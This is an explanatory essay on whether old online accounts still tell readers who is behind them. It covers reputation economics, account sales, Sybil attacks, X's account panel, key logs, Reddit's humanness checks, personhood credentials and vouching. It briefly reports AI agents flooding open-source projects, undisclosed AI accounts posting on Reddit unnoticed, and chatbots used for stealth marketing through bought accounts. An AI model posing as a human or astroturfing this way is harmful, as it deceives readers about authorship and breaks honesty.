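Making newcomers wait for access only helps if someone insists on it. The volunteer who took over event-stream in 2018 got control just by offering to help, and Collin, who was short of time and under pressure, gave Tan direct access 14 months after Tan's first patch. A maintainer with a growing pile of AI-made proposals may be more tempted to accept help from whoever seems competent, and an agent can seem competent within two weeks.

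## What does reputation theory say about how long a good name means anything?

In economic models, a good name has no fixed lifespan. It loses meaning when its holder can cut corners, or pass the name on, without anyone noticing. But a small chance of an unseen handover can also give holders a reason to keep behaving well.

Most of these models are about sellers and customers, but the reader of an old account is in much the same position as a customer. Both see a record but not who is behind it now, and have to guess what comes next. Researchers solve the models by finding an equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which nobody gains by being the only one to change.

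### Newcomers pay for the cheats

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) describes a general problem with reputation, which is that a bad one has no effect on somebody who can get a new name for free. It introduces the problem with the case of a woman, reported in the *New York Times* in 1998, who told an online eating-disorder group invented stories about her life. The group found out and chased her away. She then joined a group for sexual-abuse survivors, which also banished her, and after that she joined another.

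Their model is a game that many players repeat in random pairs. If both players cooperate, each gets 1 point. If one cheats a partner who cooperates, the cheat gets 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, both get nothing. After each round a share *α* of the players leaves for good, and the same number of newcomers arrives. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but not who is using it.

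When players can't change names, cooperation is stable because anyone who cheats gains 1 point now but loses 2 when the next partner cheats in return. When new names are free, a cheater can come back as a newcomer, so cooperation fails if people trust newcomers.

The remedy is a convention that Friedman and Resnick call paying your dues. Newcomers cooperate with established players, who sometimes cheat them anyway. In a large population with few mistakes, established players have to cheat newcomers with probability 1 ÷ ((1 − *α*)(2 − *α*)), where *α* is the share of players who leave each round. If a tenth leave each round, the probability is about 58%.

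A newcomer then averages −0.05 points in the first round and an established player averages 1.06, a gap of 1.11. An established player who cheats gains 1 point immediately, but has a 90% chance of still being in the game next round and would then be 1.11 points worse off as a newcomer. The expected loss is 0.9 × 1.11, or about 1 point, so cheating brings no profit.

The dues reduce the average payoff per round from 1 to 1 − *α*/(2 − *α*), which is 0.947 here. If a fifth of the players left each round, the average would be 0.889. Friedman and Resnick prove that no equilibrium can do substantially better in a large population where players occasionally cheat by mistake. Established players must do better than newcomers by enough to outweigh the gain from cheating, and the least wasteful way to create that gap is to let established players take points from newcomers. A harsher rule, under which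 everybody stops cooperating after the first offence, would need no dues, but one mistake would end cooperation permanently.

Real communities treat newcomers less favourably in various ways. Some eBay sellers sent goods to established buyers at once but waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear. People who traded Magic cards expected anyone without a trading record to mail their cards first. A forum that stops new accounts from posting links for a month does something similar.

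Dues work only if paying them hurts, and AI agents can now build up a history with little human effort.

### What a new name has to cost

A fee for setting up a new name can replace the dues. Cabral (2005), in *The Economics of Trust and Reputation*, works out how large the fee must be. A seller spends *e* to make a product that works, and customers pay 1 for it in advance. Money next period is worth only a fraction *δ* of money now. A seller who skips the work saves *e* now but has to pay the fee, *A*, next period. Doing the work is more profitable if *δA* is greater than *e*, so the fee must be more than *e*/*δ*. With *e* at 0.30 and *δ* at 0.9, it must be more than about 0.33.

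By this rule, a platform where a new identity costs ten cents, as on most social networks, deters cheating only when the cheater gains less than about ten cents each time.

Raising the fee drives out honest people with little money. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, rich players value money at a hundredth of what poor players do, and a tenth of all players leave each round. Their figures imply that the fee has to be about 111 to stop the rich from cheating. A poor player expects to earn only 10 points in the whole game, so they would never join. A forum would have the same trouble setting a fee that deterred a marketing firm but not somebody with a leaking dishwasher.

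### Why bad sellers buy good names

*What's in a Name?* (Tadelis, 1999) models firms whose only asset is a name that sums up their past results. Customers can't see when a name changes owner. In the model, a market for names always exists, because a departing owner has no more use for the name and a new owner can profit from customers who think nothing has changed.

Tadelis also shows that there is no equilibrium in which only good sellers buy good names. A simplified example with invented figures illustrates why. Good sellers succeed at 80% of jobs and bad ones at 20%, and half of all newcomers are good. Each seller does two jobs and retires. Customers pay in advance, and the price equals the chance of success, so a newcomer gets 0.50 for the first job. The price rises to 0.68 after a success and falls to 0.32 after a failure.

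If customers believed that only good sellers bought good names, they would pay the holder of such a name 0.80 for both jobs and would blame a failure on bad luck.

| | Good seller | Bad seller |
|---|---|---|
| Income from two jobs under a bought name | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| Average income from two jobs under a new name | 1.11 | 0.89 |
| What the bought name is worth | 0.49 | 0.71 |

The bad seller would outbid the good one because it has less chance of building a reputation from scratch, so customers could not keep believing this. The example leaves out resale and the option of dropping a name after a failure, but including them would not make the belief correct.

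Good sellers are better at keeping a name good. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) finds that competent firms are therefore most likely to buy an average reputation and try to improve it. Inept firms do better by buying a very good name and running it down, or by buying a poor one. In a later model, from *Firm Reputation with Hidden Information* (Tadelis, 2001), the price of a name rises after a success and falls after a failure, but better sellers still can't set themselves apart by buying expensive names.

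An impressive history therefore makes the person who built it easier to trust, but it also makes the name attractive to a worse buyer. Customers in these models know that names are for sale, so they trust them less. A reader who sees "member since 2009" and has never heard of account sales won't discount it, so an old account can mislead people more than the models imply.

### A long record makes lapses cheap

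A good name can also lose its meaning while it stays with one owner. Hörner's *Reputation and Competition* describes economist Bengt Holmström's argument that once a seller has a long record of good results, customers blame a bad result on luck. The seller then loses very little by taking less care.

For example, careful work might turn out well 90% of the time and careless work 50% of the time. If customers are 99.99% sure that a seller is careful, one bad result lowers their confidence to 99.95%.

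*Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) proves a general result of this kind. One long-lived seller meets a series of customers, each of whom buys once. In the main example, carelessness always earns the seller one extra point, and customers want to trust the seller only if care is more likely than not. Customers see only the results, which are more often good when the seller takes care. With some probability, the seller is a type that is always careful. Otherwise, the seller is ordinary and does whatever earns the most.

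If the seller is ordinary, customers eventually become almost certain of it. They could stay unsure for ever only if an ordinary seller's results kept looking like a careful seller's, because any lasting difference would reveal which kind of seller it was. But then customers would come to trust the seller whatever the latest result was. A lapse would do its reputation no harm, so an ordinary seller would start to lapse, and its results would differ from a careful seller's.

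The proof depends on customers seeing the seller's conduct imperfectly. If they could see it directly, a reputation could last forever, because a single lapse would expose the seller. A reputation can also last if good conduct is in the seller's interest anyway.

The theorem gives no date for the end, and a patient seller can profit from a reputation for a long time first. The time depends on how often the seller lapses. Take a seller who is careless in one job in ten, using the same success rates as before. That seller's jobs turn out well 86% of the time, against 90% for one who is always careful. Each job shifts the customers' odds, measured in natural logarithms, by an average of

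0.86 × ln(0.86 ÷ 0.90) + 0.14 × ln(0.14 ÷ 0.10) = 0.008.

Customers who start out 99% sure that the seller is always careful would need roughly 570 jobs before their confidence fell to 50%. If the seller were careless half the time, they would need about 30. Both figures assume that the seller lapses at a steady rate, which a calculating seller might not do.

If readers value an account owner's own words, an owner who sometimes pastes in a chatbot's answer is lapsing in the same way, because pasting saves effort and readers see only weak signs of it. The ten newspaper reporters who took up AI after 2022 fit this pattern, although nobody measured what their readers came to believe. Readers may also do worse than the customers in the theorem, who learn the truth because care and carelessness produce different results in the long run. If readers can't tell chatbot answers from the owner's, reading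 more of them won't reveal whether the owner is pasting.

Hörner shows how competition can restore the incentive to be careful. If customers can leave for a rival at any time, a seller has to be better than the alternatives, not just well regarded. In the equilibria Hörner concentrates on, customers leave after a single bad result. This keeps good sellers careful, but it also ruins unlucky ones. If a careful seller succeeds 95% of the time, only about 60% of careful sellers get through ten jobs without a failure.

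Newsletter subscribers can discipline a writer by cancelling their subscriptions, but someone who finds a single forum post through a search engine cannot discipline its author this way.

### How unseen replacement keeps a holder careful

Reputations stop working when customers become too sure, so a recurring source of doubt should help. Cripps and colleagues recommend including one in any model of long-run reputation.

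In Mailath and Samuelson's 2001 model, a firm occasionally leaves the market, and competent and inept newcomers compete to inherit its reputation. Competent firms then work hard to show that they aren't inept. They have to keep proving it, because customers know that an inept firm could have taken over since the last good result.

In the earlier example, suppose there is a 5% chance before each job that somebody new has taken over the name, and that one new holder in ten is always careful. Even after a perfect record, customers can be no more than 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 95.5%, sure that the current holder is careful. A bad result then lowers their confidence to about 81%. Without replacement, a bad result lowered it by only 0.04 percentage points, so the chance of replacement gives the holder much more to lose.

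Replacing the holder also lets a ruined name recover. Customers who had given up on the old holder must still allow a 0.5% chance that a careful one has just taken over, and about nine good results in a row would bring their estimate that the holder is careful back to 50%.

*Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) gives lower limits on what a long-lived player can earn when someone else can take over the name unseen. If replacement is rare and the player is patient enough, they can expect to earn nearly as much as if customers knew they were committed to the best course of action. This guarantee holds throughout the name's history, whereas without replacement it holds only at the start.

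The price a good name can sell for is another reason to behave well. Owners about to retire have little to gain from further good work unless they can sell the name. *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism* (Tadelis, 2001) finds that when names can be sold, old owners have as strong an incentive to work as young ones. In the model, society can be worse off if customers can see the sales.

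When a name changes hands without outsiders knowing, its old record becomes weaker evidence about the current holder, but that holder can have a stronger incentive to behave well.

Only the harm matters to a reader who wants to know whether a person wrote something. The incentive works through results that customers can judge, such as whether advice was correct, so it doesn't require a human author. A marketing firm that buys the dishwasher account can protect its good name by having a chatbot give sound repair advice.

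### Do names have to change hands in secret?

Economists disagree about whether trade in names does any good. Filipovich (2000) finds that in several economies with imperfectly informed buyers, trade in names doesn't improve what buyers get and can make it worse. *Trademark Sales, Entry, and Reputation* (Marvel and Ye, 2008) finds that when people value the present more than the future, everyone is worse off if trademarks can be sold. High-quality owners are more likely to find a buyer when they retire, but they expect to earn less from their reputations while they are working.

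A good name may also keep its value when its sale is public. In Deb (2012), *Observability and Sorting in a Market for Names*, customers see every sale and still trust a good name afterwards. Competent firms can also set themselves apart by buying such names, which Tadelis found they could not do when sales are hidden. If Deb's model is the better guide, a platform could tell readers that an account had changed hands without destroying its value to an honest buyer.

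Even with hidden handovers, a name's age can be informative, because holders of bad names tend to abandon them. *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) models a market with free entry and a small chance that a firm is replaced unseen. In this market, the firms with the worst reputations leave, and some come back under new names. Younger firms are more likely to leave than older ones, so names that have lasted tend to be better than average.

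This reasoning applies to accounts that people have been using and judging all along, but not to an account that an account farmer left idle for eight years, because nobody tested it in that time.

### One person with many names

The models so far assume one holder behind each name. John Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, dropped that assumption in the 2002 paper that named the Sybil attack. He considered computers that know each other only through the messages they exchange. He showed that unless a central authority vouches for identities, Sybil attacks are always possible, except under conditions he considered unrealistic.

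One defence is to test whether each identity has its own computer by giving all of them a demanding task at the same moment. An attacker with a thousand times the computing power of the weakest honest member can still pass as a thousand members. If the tests don't all happen at once, a single machine can do them one after another and pass as any number of members.

Another defence is to admit anyone whom, say, five existing members vouch for. Five conspirators can then admit as many false members as they like.

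A minimum account age is weaker than either of these defences, because one person can age many accounts at once.

Friedman and Resnick propose a central authority that would sign one permanent identifier per person for each community, without seeing which identifier the person had chosen. In their game this restores full cooperation without dues, because newcomers can show that they have committed to one name. The authority would still have to check who each applicant is, and Friedman and Resnick concede that someone could use other people's identities to get several identifiers.

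### How long before the founder is gone?

None of these models gives a rate for real accounts, so the following illustrative model uses assumed rates. If accounts pass from their founders to somebody else at a yearly rate *h* that is the same for every account and every year, the chance that the founder still holds an account after *t* years is e^(−*ht*).

| Yearly rate (*h*) | Founder still holds it after 5 years | After 10 years | After 15 years | Half of founders gone after |
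|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 86% | 69 years |
| 2% | 90% | 82% | 74% | 35 years |
| 10% | 61% | 37% | 22% | 7 years |

The dishwasher account opened in 2009. The chance that its founder still held it in 2026 would be 71% if founders lose control of their accounts at a rate of 2% a year, and 18% if the rate is 10%. If the founder proved control in 2020, perhaps by meeting another member in person, the calculation would start from that year, and the chance at the 2% rate would be 89%.

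The result depends heavily on the assumption that all accounts are alike. Suppose that a tenth of accounts change hands at 20% a year and the rest never do. The average rate at the start is still 2%, but after ten years founders still hold 91% of accounts instead of 82%, because most of the accounts in the first group have already changed hands. A reader who could tell the two groups apart could judge whether a founder still holds an account much better than one who knew only the average.

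Founders who still control their accounts also may not write every post. If founders still hold 82% of ten-year-old accounts and now let a chatbot write one post in ten, they write only about 74% of new posts from accounts that age.

### Which posts come from accounts that changed hands?

Accounts that have changed hands can be a small share of all accounts but produce a large share of a particular kind of post. Suppose 5% of accounts have changed hands and each is 20 times as likely as any other account to post a given promotion. Among 100 accounts, the five that changed hands would post, on average, 5 × 20 = 100 promotions for every 95 posted by the other 95 accounts, or about 51% of the total.

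In general, if a share *s* of accounts has changed hands and those accounts are *r* times as likely to post something, their share of such posts is

*rs* ÷ (*rs* + 1 − *s*).

With *r* still at 20, the decay model implies that if accounts are sold at a rate of 1% a year, sold accounts would write 68% of the promotions from ten-year-old accounts. At 2% a year, they would write 82%. A low rate of sales should therefore do little to reassure someone reading an enthusiastic post about a dishwasher brand.

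The same arithmetic can also be reassuring. If 5% of accounts had changed hands, but those accounts were only a fifth as likely as others to answer a stranger's question about a blocked drain, they would write about 1% of the answers. It therefore helps to consider who would want to buy an account to write this kind of post, as well as how old the account is.

### What would settle the rate?

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of *h* for any large platform. The nearest figure is an estimate by Cuevas and colleagues that about 1% of YouTube channels a year turn into unrelated channels. That could imply quite different values of *h*. If every change followed a sale, and half of all buyers changed the channel's identity, *h* would be 2%. If half of the changes were creators reinventing their own channels, and only one buyer in ten changed the identity, *h* would be 5%. A forum,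 where an account has no subscribers to sell, could have a very different rate.

A good measurement would use a random sample of accounts, because a sample drawn from marketplaces would include only accounts that are for sale. With 10,000 accounts and a true rate of 1% a year, about 100 would change hands in a year, enough to estimate *h* to within about 0.2 percentage points. The study would need to report separate rates for old and new accounts, and for busy and idle ones, because an average can hide differences between them. It would also need to run for several years to show whether the rate has risen since ChatGPT's release.

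Recognising that an account has changed hands is harder. Platforms could look for accounts whose password, recovery email, device and usual location all changed within a few days. Some of those owners will only have moved house and bought a new phone, so a platform would have to test the method on accounts it knew had been sold, including some bought by researchers. Those accounts would also help to measure *r*, if the researchers compared what other buyers posted through similar accounts with what unsold accounts of the same age and size posted over the same months.

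## Can an account's history be tied to the person who built it?

An account's history can be tied to the person who built it only in part, and mostly for future activity. A site can make it harder to transfer an account unnoticed, or ask the holder to prove that they are a person, but no check made in 2026 can establish who was using the account in 2015.

### What X displays about an account

On 21 November 2025, X began rolling out a panel called "About this account", which opens when a reader taps the joining date on a profile. *Understanding X's "About this Account" Feature* (2025) lists its fields: the original joining date, the number of username changes and the date of the last one, the country or region where the account is based, and how its user connects. When X announced a test in October, Roboin's *X to display username change history and base country* (2025) said it was unclear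 whether readers would see the old names.

Soon after the country field appeared, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported in *Fortune* that some vocal accounts in Donald Trump's "Make America Great Again" movement, including some with thousands of followers, were based abroad. This is evidence that the profiles were misleading, but not that the accounts had been sold, because the same people may have run them from the start.

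A username change is a better sign of a sale, and Storyboard18 says the panel can reveal repurposed profiles. But people also change their usernames for innocent reasons, and a buyer who keeps the old one doesn't add to the count of username changes.

The main objection is that the panel exposes people who have good reason to hide. Human Rights Watch's *X's Location Disclosure Undermines User Safety* (2025) warns of privacy violations and of governments pursuing critics across borders. X lets users show a region instead of a country, an option that its head of product, Nikita Bier, said was for places "where speech has penalties" (LatestLY, 2025). X also shows a warning when it detects a VPN, a service that hides a user's location (PiunikaWeb, 2025). A professional seller can avoid the warning that a dissident with an ordinary VPN would get by renting a home internet connection in whichever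 country the profile claims.

Sites could also show long gaps in an account's activity. Tuğrulcan Elmas, Rebekah Overdorf and Karl Aberer searched archived Twitter data for accounts that had taken on a new identity, and flagged more than 100,000. Such changes were more likely after a period of inactivity and the deletion of old tweets. A line such as "no posts from 2018 to 2026, 400 posts deleted" would be easy for a site to add, because it already holds the data. But it would cast unfair doubt on people who come back after a long break, and sellers could avoid it by occasionally posting from the accounts they plan to sell.

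### Logging the keys

Messaging apps have a stronger way to record changes. An app that encrypts messages has to look up the recipient's public key, and a hacker or dishonest operator who controls the server could supply a false key and read the messages. Key transparency guards against this by recording the directory of accounts and keys in an append-only log. WhatsApp introduced one in 2023, and Apple added one for iMessage later that year.

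Each user's phone looks up its own entry in the log and raises an alarm if it finds a key it didn't create. A sender's phone requests an inclusion proof, which shows that the recipient's key is in the log, and outside auditors check that entries are only added, never changed or removed. To stop strangers from using the log as a list of customers, the operator replaces each name with a value that only the operator can compute but others can check.

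The social network Bluesky applies a similar idea to public accounts. It keeps a dated log of changes to each account's name and key. But the server that hosts an account normally holds its keys, and the user logs in with a password. Anyone who buys the password posts with the same key as the previous owner, and the log does not change.

Letting users hold their own keys would help only a little. A buyer who installed a new key would leave an entry in the log, but a seller could just as easily hand over the old secret key, or the phone that contains it. The log shows which key is in force but not who knows it. Requiring the old key to sign the new one would stop a thief who had only the password, but a willing seller would sign the new key for the buyer.

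Honest owners also change keys. As a hypothetical example, suppose owners get a new phone and a new key every three years, and 1% of accounts are sold each year to buyers who all install new keys. Out of 10,000 accounts, about 3,333 would get a new key in a year because the owner changed phones, and 100 would get one because of a sale. Only about 3% of new keys would then come from sales.

### Reddit asks whether anyone is there

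Another approach is to ignore an account's history and check whether a person is using it now. PYMNTS's *Reddit Wants Users to Prove They Are Human* reports that Reddit began these checks on 26 March 2026 for accounts that behave suspiciously. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* quotes the company's promise that the checks would be rare and would confirm "there is a person behind the account, not who that person is". Posting unusually fast can trigger a check. Reddit may restrict an account that fails, and it labels permitted bots "[App]".

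Reddit's first checks use Face ID and passkeys, according to Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown*. A passkey is a secret key stored on a phone, computer or small hardware device. The site sends a random value, the owner unlocks the key with a fingerprint, face or PIN, and the device signs the value. Reddit concedes that this proves only that "a human probably did something". One person can pass the check for fifty accounts, and someone who buys an old account can pass as easily as the person who created it.

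Reddit says that any outside verifiers it uses won't learn usernames and that Reddit won't learn real identities (Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity*). It regards government ID as a last resort, for countries whose laws require it.

Checking only suspicious accounts spares most users, but it misses any bot that doesn't look suspicious. Suppose a million accounts include 10,000 bots, and the triggers flag 60% of the bots and one in a thousand humans. Reddit would then check 6,000 bots and 990 people, and would miss the other 4,000 bots.

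Reddit does not appear to have published any results from its new checks. Shopifreaks' *Reddit launches human verification for suspected bot accounts* (2026) reports that Reddit removes 100,000 bot and spam accounts each day, but it was already doing so when the checks began. Two cases point to errors in both directions. In *Who goes there?*, kellenbetts describes being banned as a spammer or bot after one day on Reddit. The essay contrasts this with 34 AI accounts that University of Zurich researchers ran there for four months, posting more than a thousand times without anyone noticing. That experiment ended in 2025, so it did not test the new checks, and one person's ban does not show how often Reddit makes that mistake.

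A human marketer passes any test of whether a user is human, so Reddit also needs ways to judge conduct. In July, Bloomberg's *Reddit Is Cracking Down on AI Marketing Slop With Its Own AI* (2026) described Reddit's use of AI against stealth marketing, which brands post there in the hope that chatbots will repeat it. The firm that bought the dishwasher account might be doing this kind of marketing.

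### One credential for each person

A more ambitious proposal would limit how many accounts a person can have verified. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a digital credential that lets people show a website that they are human without revealing who they are. An issuer, such as a government, company or charity, would give each person at most one.

At enrolment, the issuer checks that the applicant is a real person who hasn't enrolled before. It can rely on an identity document, a body measurement such as an iris scan, or the word of existing members. The applicant's phone then creates a pair of keys and keeps the secret one, and the issuer adds the public one to a list of valid keys.

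To use the credential, the phone sends the website a zero-knowledge proof that the phone holds a secret key matching one of the public keys on the list. The proof convinces the site that this is true without revealing anything else, including which public key matches.

The site also needs to stop the same person from registering twice. The phone therefore computes a nullifier, a number that depends on the secret key and the site's name. The toy rule from the hash tree (three times the first number plus seven times the second, keeping the last two digits) can stand in for the real calculation. If the secret key is 42 and a repair forum's code is 15, the sum is 126 + 105 = 231, and the nullifier is 31. A second attempt to register gives 31 again, so the forum refuses it. At a dating site with the code 60, the sum is 126 + 420 = 546, and the same person's nullifier is 46. Real nullifiers use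 functions that nobody can run backwards, so the two sites can't tell that 31 and 46 belong to one person.

Adler and colleagues mainly want to limit mass deception, but the nullifier could also tie an account to one holder over time. If the forum had stored the number 31 when the dishwasher account opened, it could ask for a fresh proof every year. A buyer's phone would produce a different number, so the seller would have to hand over the credential as well, and could then no longer register on any site that asked for it. A credential attached in 2026 would give no evidence about who held the account before then.

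### What exists so far

The largest working system is World, which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, co-founded. Its Orb, a metal sphere, photographs a person's face and irises before issuing a World ID. Adler and colleagues put World at 6 million sign-ups in July 2024. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) gives the company's latest count as about 18 million verified people. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) reports plans to expand across Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. The Zoom version opened to business customers on 18 October (Torpey, *Your Boss May Soon Want to Scan Your Eyes*, 2026). The app is available in more than 150 countries, but people still have to visit an Orb to prove they are human (EconoTimes, *World Opens Its Identity App for Downloads in More Than 150 Countries*, 2026).

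Two of the three lead authors of *Personhood credentials* worked at OpenAI, and the paper includes a statement that it does not endorse World.

Every European Union member state must offer residents a free digital identity wallet by December 2026. Porcelli proposes that one registered service should check the wallet and give its owner a batch of anonymous tokens, each valid for one session at a site. But the wallets let a person use several pseudonyms with the same service, and delete them. Someone could return under a new pseudonym for another batch, so the limit on tokens would apply to each pseudonym rather than each person until the wallets change.

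### Renting a person

Even a credential that works perfectly can be rented out. Idena, a blockchain launched in 2019, aimed to give every verified person one account, with an equal vote and an equal reward. Every one to three weeks, all members logged in at the same moment and had two minutes to solve six picture puzzles that programs couldn't yet solve, so hardly anyone could pass for more than one account. Idena also locked up a fifth of each account's earnings. This made buying an account risky, because a seller who had kept the key could withdraw that money after the sale, which cancelled the account's verified status.

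*Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) found that these defences held against bots and account sales, but operators began getting participants to pass the tests and share their secret keys, at best paying them for it. The rewards were only $2 to $14 per round. By May 2022, 23 entities controlled at least about 40% of the accounts, and three of those controlled about 19%. Nikulin is a founder of Idena and Berman holds its currency, which makes such an unflattering result easier to believe.

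Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms", where people verify accounts and pass them to AI. They suggest a low limit on accounts per credential, and credentials that expire or need regular proof that the original holder still has them. Idena tested people more often than any forum would, and the rented people kept turning up, which counts against relying on regular proof. But Idena's reward rates support the limit. At those rates, with a round every three weeks, renting a thousand people would cost between about $35,000 and $243,000 a year, compared with about $100 for a thousand verification codes for ordinary accounts.

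Renting credentials is expensive for a spammer but cheap for a government. A site also can't easily tell rental from honest use. Porcelli's scheme lets people lend a token to their own AI assistant, and a sold token looks the same as a lent one. *Scarcity Is Not Enough* (2026) argues more generally that such guarantees hold only to the extent that people can't resell or share the credential.

### Theft, exclusion and the issuer

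An issuer that protects privacy by keeping no record of who holds which credential can't easily tell which one to cancel when somebody reports a stolen phone. Adler and colleagues suggest backup codes and short expiry dates, and accept that some issuers may tolerate imperfect recovery. But if replacements are too easy to get, people can collect several credentials.

About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a site that required government-backed credentials would shut them out. The paper proposes accepting several kinds of issuer and keeping credentials optional where possible. But a site that accepts three issuers may have to allow each person three accounts, and if credentials are optional, readers may come to distrust people who have none, as the paper acknowledges.

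The cryptography hides which credential somebody uses, but sites can still track visitors by their browsers and network addresses. The issuer also knows who enrolled. Porcelli points out that a government issuer knows which residents hold proofs, though not what they read, and can stop a person getting more by cancelling their identity data. Adler and colleagues warn that a hostile government could withhold credentials from dissidents, and that an issuer could hand out false ones or become less trustworthy as its staff change. They recommend audits, public oversight and a choice of issuers.

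### When Twitter sold its badge

Twitter's blue badge shows how the company that runs a trust anchor can change its meaning. From 2009, the badge marked accounts that staff had checked, mostly those of well-known people and organisations. On 9 November 2022, two weeks after Elon Musk bought the company, Twitter began selling the same badge for $7.99 a month. The next day, an account with a paid badge impersonated the drug company Eli Lilly and announced that insulin was free. Twitter stopped the sales within days and resumed them in December.

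For months after that, accounts Twitter had checked and accounts that paid for a subscription had the same badge. At first a reader could click it to see which kind it was, but in early April 2023 Twitter replaced the two explanations with one that covered both. On 20 April it began removing the old badges from accounts that hadn't subscribed.

Readers had learned to treat the badge as proof of identity, and it lost that meaning without any forgery. The paid badge still meant something, because $96 a year is a far bigger obstacle to a bot farm than a ten-cent code, and Musk gave deterring bots as one reason for the subscription. The change also affected old posts, because Twitter displays an account's current badge beside them. A web archive's snapshot from 2021 is now better evidence of a past check by Twitter than the live page is. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million,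 partly because it considered the paid badge deceptive.

### Letting members vouch for newcomers

Open-source projects overwhelmed by AI-generated proposals have tried relying on people they know. In February 2026 Mitchell Hashimoto, who created the terminal program Ghostty, released a tool called Vouch. A project keeps a text file of people its maintainers have vouched for, and the tool can automatically close proposals from anyone else. Maintainers can also denounce someone, and a project can trust another's list.

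A vouching requirement would have slowed Kai Gritun, the AI agent that sent proposals to 95 projects in two weeks, because it would have needed an introduction at each one. It would hardly have slowed Jia Tan, whose patches to xz were good for two years, because Lasse Collin, the maintainer Tan deceived, would have done the vouching.

Communities differ in what they do when a member vouches for the wrong person. Lobsters, a discussion site for programmers, publishes who invited whom, and its moderators may withdraw a member's right to invite others if someone they invited turns out to be a spammer. Proof of Humanity, a registry that combines vouching with video, can remove members who vouched for a duplicate or invented person. Strict penalties make members careful, but also give them little reason to vouch for strangers.

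Mistakes accumulate along a chain of introductions. If 2% of vouches are mistaken, and nobody admitted by mistake ever brings in an honest newcomer, 98% of people one step from the founders are honest, but only about 82% of those ten steps away are. Shared lists save newcomers from starting again at every project, but they also pass one maintainer's mistake on to all the others. Vouching is also a poor way to limit each person to one credential, since, as Adler and colleagues note, somebody with several separate social circles could get one through each.

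Websites may soon vouch for their users too. Under Mozilla's June 2026 design, *PACT*, a site where somebody has an account in good standing can give their browser an anonymous endorsement to use on other sites. Cloudflare announced that the makers of Chrome, Edge and Firefox had committed to developing the system and submitting it as a standard. It is meant to limit how much each visitor can do, not to prove that they are human, and AI agents can use it.

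The receiving site doesn't learn which endorser vouched for a newcomer, so it has to give every newcomer the access suited to the weakest endorser it accepts. Mozilla's remedy is to let sites compute an overall abuse score for each endorser without identifying anyone's visits. The design could also make aged accounts more valuable, because a buyer could use one in good standing to gain access to other sites.

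### Who holds the account, and who wrote the post?

| Proposal | Would it reveal a sale? | Does it show that a human holds the account? | Does it show that a human wrote the post? |
|---|---|---|---|
| X's account panel | Sometimes, if the name or country changes | No | No |
| Log of account keys | Only if the buyer installs a new key | No | No |
| Reddit's check | No | Probably, at that moment | No |
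| Personhood credential, shown once | No | Only at registration | No |
| Personhood credential, shown regularly | Yes, unless the seller lends the credential too | Yes, though the person may be rented | No |
| Vouching | Only if the voucher notices | In the voucher's opinion | No |

The last column reflects a deliberate choice by the designers. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, told an interviewer that the question is whether a human is using Reddit at that moment, "regardless of the tooling you're using" (Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*). Reddit leaves AI-written posts alone if a person is behind the account. Porcelli accepts that a machine may have written a page that a person vouches for. Adler and colleagues acknowledge that someone could verify a dating profile and then have an AI agent run it.

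Asking for the credential with every post wouldn't change this, since a person can approve a chatbot's text as easily as their own. A site that banned such use would need other evidence, and Adler and colleagues suggest looking for accounts that are active at all hours. A credential can still limit the damage. If each person can have only one verified account, the marketing firm can post a chatbot's praise for a dishwasher from one account for each person it employs or pays, instead of from a thousand accounts it bought.
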